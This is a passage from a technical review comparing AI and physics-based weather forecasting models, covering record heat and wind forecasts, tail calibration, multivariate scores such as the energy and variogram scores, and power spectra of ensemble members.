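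A forecaster can use this information even when the model's forecasts are too mild. If a forecast of 36°C has often been followed by 40°C, a forecaster who knows this can warn of 40°C the next time the model predicts 36°C.

For records, however, the method cannot produce such a warning in advance. Its distributions contain only outcomes that occurred in the data used to fit them. If those data are part of the archive that defines the record, every forecast gives a new record a probability of zero. Biegert and colleagues show that all models would then get the same score. The potential score measures how well a model's forecasts sort the record cases in hindsight, and a weather service would need another method to turn those forecasts into probabilities.

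Biegert and colleagues describe a parallel study, co-authored by Zhang, that tested the disagreement more directly. It compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora on monthly records in 2022. All four models started from the same analyses and were scored against them.

| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Observed records only | HRES favoured |
| Threshold-weighted potential CRPS | HRES best at short lead times, no consistent winner later |
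| Threshold-weighted squared error, all cases | HRES worst at longer lead times |

The AI models forecast records less often, so most of their threshold-weighted error came from misses, while most of HRES's came from false alarms. A decomposition of the scores attributed the changes in ranking mainly to miscalibration, not to differences in how well the models separate extreme days from others. This supports the view that much of HRES's advantage on observed records comes from the size of its forecast extremes. HRES still has a real lead in the first days, when Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap.

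### AI ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues tested the prediction that AI ensembles would have the same weakness. They compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast with the IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They set a separate ERA5 threshold for every grid cell, month and hour of the day, so nighttime temperatures could also count as records. The table shows their results for record heat, with HRES-fc0 as the reference. The Brier skill is for forecasts 72 hours ahead, and the misses cover lead times from 12 to 120 hours.

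| System | Brier skill over the raw IFS ensemble | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | **24%** | 9–17% |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | 11–21% |
| IFS ensemble, statistically corrected | 14% | **9–16%** |
| IFS ensemble, raw | 0% | 39–45% |

The threshold-weighted CRPS showed similar advantages, about 20% for GenCast and 22–24% for WeatherNext 2. Both AI systems were significantly better than the raw IFS ensemble at every threshold and lead time. Their advantage on records was largest over Asia. In Australia and the southern middle latitudes, GenCast's advantage shrank to 1–2%, while WeatherNext 2's was 9–12%. Results were less consistent with ERA5 as the reference, but station measurements supported the AI systems' advantage.

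The miss rate, the share of records above every member, is easy to understand but has the same flaw as other measures computed only from observed extremes. In the example with equal signal and noise, about 39% of the days at +4°C would be warmer than all 50 members of an ideal ensemble, compared with 2% of all days. A high miss rate on records therefore does not by itself show that an ensemble is faulty. The measure also favors systems that forecast too many records, which is partly why the corrected IFS ensemble had the lowest miss rate. Its Brier score, which also counts false alarms, was clearly worse than those of the AI systems.

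### Tail calibration

An ensemble can be well calibrated overall but unreliable for extremes. Allen and colleagues proposed a stricter test in 2025 that considers only the part of the forecast beyond a threshold $t$. Exceedances should occur as often as the forecasts say on average:

$$P(Y>t)=\mathbb{E}\left[1-F(t)\right]$$

The forecast should also be right about how far the outcome goes beyond $t$. For outcomes above the threshold, the distribution of the excess is

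$$F_t(y)=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

and its values at the outcomes should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, about half of the exceedances should be beyond the median that the forecasts gave for exceedances.

Wessel and colleagues applied both tests to 72-hour forecasts. Values above the local 90th percentile occurred 14% more often than the raw IFS ensemble predicted, and records 48% more often. The statistical correction went too far, and records occurred 28% less often than forecast. Wessel and colleagues suspect that the normal distributions used in the correction have tails that are too heavy for record heat. For both AI ensembles, exceedances occurred 3–6% less often than forecast, and their sizes were also close to those forecast. So the AI ensembles' better scores on record heat did not come with unreliable probabilities, at least when verified against HRES-fc0.

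### Scores beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues set the threshold beyond the old record. They used ERA5 records from 1979 to 2021 and measured the distance beyond each record in standard deviations of the local year-to-year variation in the month's highest or lowest value. Where the monthly maximum varies little, two standard deviations may be only a few degrees, but that is still a large margin for that place.

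In 48-hour forecasts for 2022, all four AI ensembles scored better than the IFS ensemble on the threshold-weighted CRPS for record temperatures, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, they were 2–10% better for heat and 9–17% better for cold. Three of the four were also 16–19% better for record winds at 48 hours, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse.

For heat, the lead over the IFS ensemble grew to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. Only 28 of about 4.8 million cases were that hot, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwaves. The size of the lead also depends on how badly the IFS ensemble does. If the lead grew because of better forecasts of extraordinary heat, that would be the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues expected.

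Van Velthoven and colleagues also computed the ordinary CRPS on observed records only. It sometimes gave the opposite ranking. The table compares AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble 48 hours ahead:

| System and event | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases | CRPS, observed events only |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2, heat beyond the record | 20.8% better | 3.1% worse |
| WeatherNext 2, heat two standard deviations beyond | 60.9% better | 17.9% worse |
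| ArchesWeatherGen, wind beyond the record | 18.9% better | 31.3% worse |
| U-Cast, wind beyond the record | 16.1% better | 26.7% worse |

The two scores count different cases and different parts of the distribution. To separate these effects, Van Velthoven and colleagues split the threshold-weighted score into contributions from records and from all other cases. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for record heat came from cases without a record. On the records, its threshold-weighted score was almost the same as the IFS ensemble's. For the other three AI ensembles, cases without a record contributed 54–58% of the improvement, so they also forecast the records better.

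Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, and a warning service that often predicts records that do not occur will lose its audience. But WeatherNext 2's result does not show better forecasts of heatwaves, which is how readers will probably understand "20.8% better on record heat".

Some of the IFS ensemble's false alarms may come from the difference between its climate and ERA5's. The ensemble predicted heat two standard deviations beyond the record 8.3 times as often as it occurred in ERA5. A simple local correction could remove much of this excess and reduce the AI models' lead.

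The cold results are stronger evidence that WeatherNext 2 forecasts the extreme events themselves better than the IFS ensemble. At two standard deviations beyond the cold record, its average threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.38 degrees in the 203 cases where such cold was observed, compared with 0.74 for the IFS ensemble. Its total score was 41.5% better, despite slightly more error in the remaining cases.

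### HRES and record winds

Zhang and colleagues' result holds up best for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single-valued models for 2020 on a coarser grid. Over all land cases 48 hours ahead, the three AI models had lower wind errors against ERA5 than HRES did, at 0.57–0.63 m/s compared with 0.65. But on observed wind records, HRES had the lowest RMSE, at 1.35 m/s compared with 1.50–1.60. It also had the lowest RMSE when HRES-fc0 was used to select the records, measure the errors or do both, and at lead times of five and ten days.

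The forecaster's dilemma may explain part of this lead. HRES forecast 4,438 wind records, 66% more than ERA5 contained, while each AI model forecast no more than 1,344. The evaluation covers only observed records, so it does not penalise the extra ones.

| Wind records, 48 hours ahead | HRES | FuXi |
|---|---|---|
| Precision against ERA5 | 25% | **70%** |
| Recall against ERA5 | **43%** | 24% |
| Precision against HRES-fc0 | 50% | **74%** |
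| Recall against HRES-fc0 | **43%** | 13% |

When Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only cases in which both HRES and a given AI model forecast a wind record, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, and the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed. Overforecasting cannot explain HRES's lead against HRES-fc0, because HRES-fc0 contained 5,096 wind records, more than HRES forecast. Someone who takes a single forecast at face value and wants to miss as few record winds as possible would do better with HRES. This matters more at longer lead times, when smoothing is stronger. At ten days, FuXi forecast only 38 wind records all year.

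Most AI ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on the threshold-weighted score for record winds, so these wind results do not carry over directly to them. But their advantage is less secure for wind than for temperature. At a lead time of ten days and a threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 both scored almost 5% worse than the IFS ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 forecast such winds more than five times as often as they occurred.

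These comparisons do not show whether AI models can extrapolate in general. A heat record in one place may resemble weather that a globally trained model has seen elsewhere, and an unfamiliar weather pattern can occur without breaking a record. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on how well AI models forecast events beyond their training data, but that such limits do not yet make AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. For a more direct test, they recommend removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still forecast them.

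## What scores computed point by point cannot see

Evaluators usually compute RMSE and CRPS separately for each place, time and variable, then average the results. These averages do not depend on how a forecast combines its values, for example whether it predicts heavy rain in one valley at a time or in all of them at once.

### Two forecasts with equal scores

Suppose a river basin has 100 grid cells. Two large ensembles both forecast normally distributed rainfall with a mean of 20 mm and a standard deviation of 5 mm in every cell, which is the correct distribution for each cell. In the first ensemble the cells are fully linked, so a member that is 3 mm above the mean in one cell is 3 mm above it in all of them. In the second, the cells vary independently.

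| | Linked cells | Independent cells |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the ensemble mean, each cell | 5 mm | 5 mm |
| CRPS, each cell | 2.82 mm | 2.82 mm |
| Spread of the basin average | 5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Chance that the basin average exceeds 25 mm | 16% | practically 0 |

Independent departures mostly cancel in the basin average, so its spread differs tenfold between the two ensembles. If the river floods when the basin average reaches 25 mm, one ensemble gives a serious warning and the other gives none. Even computing the RMSE of the ensemble mean for the basin average would not separate them, because both have the same mean.

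The same problem arises over time. *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Swiss heat warnings, which depend on the daily mean temperature over three consecutive days. If each day has a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that all three do is 30% if the days are fully linked and 2.7% if they are independent. Similarly, a power grid operator needs to know how likely the wind is to drop at all wind farms at once.

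An evaluator who knows which quantity the user needs can compute it from each ensemble member and then score it with the CRPS. Pic and colleagues show that the score stays proper under any such transformation. If the cells are fully linked in reality, the CRPS of the basin average is 2.82 mm for the linked ensemble and 3.73 mm for the independent one. Like CRPS-Sum, this score does not measure how well the ensemble predicts the distribution of rain within the basin.

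Ignoring the exact position can also be useful, because it avoids the double penalty. One way to do this, also used in the fractions skill score, is to compare the share of cells above a threshold. In the earlier row of ten cells, the outcome and the forecast that placed the rain one cell off each have one cell above 8 mm, so that forecast's error is zero. The blurred forecast had the lowest RMSE, but it scores worse here because it has no cells above 8 mm.

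### The energy score and the variogram score

A public benchmark cannot score every total that a user might need. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed, instead extends the CRPS to a whole list of values:

$$\text{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

Here $y$ is the list of observed values, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws of the whole list from the forecast. The double bars stand for the distance between two lists, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their matching entries. For a single value, the energy score equals the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper, so only the true joint distribution has the best expected score.

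The energy score reacts rather weakly to wrong correlations, however. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, therefore proposed the variogram score, which compares the differences between pairs of values:

$$\text{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\left(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\right)^2$$

The exponent $p$ is usually 0.5 or 1, and the weights $w_{ij}$ can give neighbouring places more influence. The next table gives these scores for the basin, again assuming that the cells are fully linked in the real weather.

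| Expected score | Linked ensemble | Independent ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, average over cells | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| CRPS of the basin average | **2.82** | 3.73 |
| Energy score | **28.2** | 32.3 |
| Variogram score with $p=1$, per pair of cells | **0** | 31.8 |

The independent ensemble's energy score is only 15% worse, even though this ensemble completely misses the flood risk. The variogram score separates the two ensembles much more clearly, because linked cells never differ from each other, while independent cells differ by 5.6 mm on average.

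The variogram score also misses some errors. Adding 10 mm to the forecast in every cell leaves it unchanged, since the differences between cells stay the same. Nor does it depend on the sign of a difference, so a forecast with the north 5 degrees warmer than the south scores the same as one with the south 5 degrees warmer. The score is proper but not strictly proper, so evaluators need to combine it with a score such as the CRPS that measures errors in the values themselves.

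Researchers disagree about how much the energy score's weak reaction to wrong correlations matters. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, simulated pairs of normally distributed values. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast assumed 0.3, the energy score worsened by about 5% and the variogram score by about 25%, while the CRPS did not change. They argue that such percentages are a poor guide, because a small difference can still be significant if it is consistent from one forecast to the next. The energy score detected wrong correlations comparably well when judged by the Diebold–Mariano test.

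Their simulation used 16,384 members for each forecast of just two values, which is far from typical in weather forecasting. Pic and colleagues report that the energy score gets worse at separating forecasts as the number of values grows. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) also found it generally weaker than the alternatives on financial data. The variogram score with $p=0.5$ had the lowest error rate there, but the study recommends using several scores.

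### Power spectra

A power spectrum shows how much of the variation in a field occurs at each spatial scale. To compute it, an evaluator breaks a map into waves of different lengths and adds up the squared amplitudes at each length. In the basin example, each member of the linked ensemble departs from the ensemble mean by the same amount everywhere, so all the power in these departures is at the largest scale. The independent ensemble's departures have equal power at every scale, a pattern called white noise.

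Spectra can reveal faults that hardly affect the CRPS. Suppose large weather systems give a temperature a standard deviation of 1 degree, and unpredictable small-scale detail adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. If all distributions are normal, a forecast that omits this detail has an expected CRPS less than 0.001% above the best possible value.

Forecasts smoothed by their training typically lack detail. *Exploring the differences in atmospheric mesoscale kinetic energy spectra* (Li et al., 2025) compared the winds in Pangu-Weather and ERA5 over ten days in July 2021. At 850 and 300 hPa, Pangu-Weather had too little energy in waves shorter than about 1,000 km. At 100 hPa, the shortfall began at about 2,000 km.

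A forecast can have a realistic spectrum and still be wrong, because the spectrum depends on the size of the waves and not on their position. Last month's weather map, for example, has a realistic spectrum but would be a terrible forecast for tomorrow. Checking the spectrum makes sense only for individual ensemble members, because the ensemble mean should lose energy in short waves as they become unpredictable.

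### Noise in AI ensembles

GenCast avoids the smoothness of earlier AI models, but some of its fine detail seems to be noise. Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology examined a year of GenCast forecasts from 2021 in *A Spectral Test of the Butterfly Effect* (2026). They measured the kinetic energy of the wind at 300 hPa, the height of the jet stream, for lead times from 12 hours to 10 days.

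*Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a summary of the study, reports that GenCast was realistic at the scale of large weather systems. Below about 400 km, its spectrum became flat, like that of white noise. Energy at the smallest scales rose with lead time in GenCast but fell in HRES and the IFS ensemble.

A second test supported this reading. The researchers split the wind into a rotating part and a part that converges or diverges. In GenCast the two parts had equal energy at these scales, as they would in pure noise. Kim suspects this energy is left over from the random noise that GenCast builds each forecast from. The team found the same flat spectrum in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS ENS.

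Noise this fine has little effect on a score for the wind at one place, but it can be large compared with the difference in wind between neighbouring grid cells. Maps of how sharply the wind's energy changes from place to place showed narrow filaments along the edges of the jet stream for ERA5, HRES and the IFS ensemble, whereas a noise-like pattern covered the map for GenCast.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms these results for the wind at 500 hPa. In five-day forecasts, GenCast and AIFS ENS gained energy in short waves while the IFS ensemble lost it, but the overall spectra of both AI models looked realistic, without an obvious plateau. The coarser grid may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues converted all forecasts to a 1-degree grid, which cannot represent waves shorter than about 220 km and averages out much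 of the noise between neighbouring cells. GenCast's own grid can represent waves as short as about 55 km.

They suggest that the extra energy comes from feeding the models random numbers that are independent from place to place. Two other AI ensembles use spatially correlated noise and did not gain energy in this way. In FourCastNet 3, the energy of the short waves stayed roughly constant apart from a peak near 400 km. The energy fell in NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based core with neural networks, but that model had too little energy in waves shorter than about 570 km. The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and all the forecasts started on a single day, 26 June 2021.

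Chen and colleagues attribute the IFS ensemble's loss of energy to a transfer to larger waves, while the summary of Kim's study attributes it to dissipation. Both processes remove energy from short waves, so a falling spectrum alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Spectra cover only part of what makes a forecast physically realistic. Bröcker and colleagues also want evaluators to check whether AI forecasts conserve mass, keep wind and pressure in balance, and produce realistic storms and droughts.

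### Training on whole fields and separate scales

If the CRPS at each point does not constrain the joint behaviour, developers could train on a score that does. In July 2026, Lang and colleagues at ECMWF reported two sets of experiments with versions of AIFS-CRPS on a grid of about 1 degree. In the first set, they trained three models that differed only in the training score:

- the almost fair CRPS at each grid point
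- the energy score of the whole global field, computed for one variable at a time
- a local energy score, computed for each grid point together with its 16 nearest neighbours, plus a small share of the global energy score

The local score needs this addition because it ignores links between distant places. Lang and colleagues compared eight-member forecasts for 2022, using the fair CRPS. Outside the tropics, the three models were about equally good. In the tropics, the model trained on the local energy score was somewhat better than the others, and the one trained on the global energy score was somewhat worse. They reached the same conclusions when they verified the forecasts with the energy scores, so training on the global energy score gave no advantage even on that score.

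For the second set, they trained twelve smaller models and examined the spectra of temperature, north–south wind and geopotential at 500 hPa. Both the plain CRPS and the global energy score left small-scale variability poorly constrained. Forecasts were more realistic when the training score treated different scales separately. One method smooths each field by different amounts, takes the differences between the smoothed versions, and scores each of the resulting layers. Another directly scores the waves that make up each field.

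The temperature example shows why this helps. Leaving out the small-scale detail barely changed the CRPS of the total temperature, but if the evaluator scores that detail as a separate layer, a forecast without it has a 41% higher CRPS for that layer than an ideal forecast.

The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the method. Scoring the waves without extra weights helped less than scoring the layers, but the spectra became very similar once Lang and colleagues weighted the waves by wavelength. They chose these weights roughly, without tuning. Geopotential remained the hardest variable to get right, and some models overcorrected, producing too little small-scale change early in the forecast.

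These experiments show that models with similar CRPS training can produce quite different spectra, but they do not establish that spectra can be improved without reducing skill. The skill comparison covered three models, and the spectra came from twelve others that were smaller and had less training. Lang and colleagues caution that larger models with longer training might need less help with small scales. ECMWF has nevertheless adopted a scale-aware training score for its operational AI ensemble. Chen and colleagues tested version 1.0 of AIFS ENS, so their findings may not apply to the current version.

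### Joint skill from point-by-point training

WeatherNext 2 is the best evidence that a model can learn joint behaviour without a score that measures it. Alet and colleagues trained it only on the CRPS of individual values. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee realistic joint behaviour, because a separate model for each place could have a perfect CRPS everywhere and still treat all places as independent.

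The comparison covers forecasts for 2023 from WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast. GenCast is a demanding baseline for this purpose because it was trained to produce whole weather states. The table shows how much lower WeatherNext 2's CRPS was on average.

| Quantity scored | Improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| Individual values | 6.5% |
| Averages over areas 120 to 3,828 km across | 8.7% |
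| Maxima over the same areas | 7.5% |
| Wind speed at 10 m, computed from its two components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between 300 and 500 hPa | 7.8% |

The results for areas depend on links between places, and the last two results depend on links between variables. Better forecasts of the individual values could explain part of these gains. But if WeatherNext 2 had treated neighbouring places as independent, its area averages would have had far too little spread, and it could hardly have beaten GenCast on them.

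Forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks also improved. At lead times of 3 to 5.5 days, the average track of WeatherNext 2's ensemble was about as accurate as GenCast's at a lead time one day shorter. Part of this gain comes from the tracking software, which works better with WeatherNext 2's six-hour steps than with GenCast's twelve-hour steps. A version of WeatherNext 2 with twelve-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast at lead times of two days or more.

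Alet and colleagues think the way the model produces randomness explains this. At each step of a member's forecast, the model draws only 32 random numbers and uses the same ones everywhere on the globe to alter the network's calculations. These numbers determine all the variation in some 87 million output values, so the model cannot easily vary one place without also varying its neighbours. Alet and colleagues speculate that learning the real links between places is therefore the easiest way to get a good CRPS at all of them. A smaller version trained only on single steps still beat GenCast on nearly all measures, so the result does not depend on the model's size or on training over several steps.

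The same restriction may cause some of the model's faults. Some humidity forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's mesh, and Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 numbers may be slightly too few. More generally, Kossaifi and colleagues note that models trained directly on the CRPS can fail to reproduce the energy of the shortest waves accurately. WeatherNext 2 combines four separately trained networks. The developers discovered from average spectra that one of the original four produced some unstable forecasts, and they trained a replacement.
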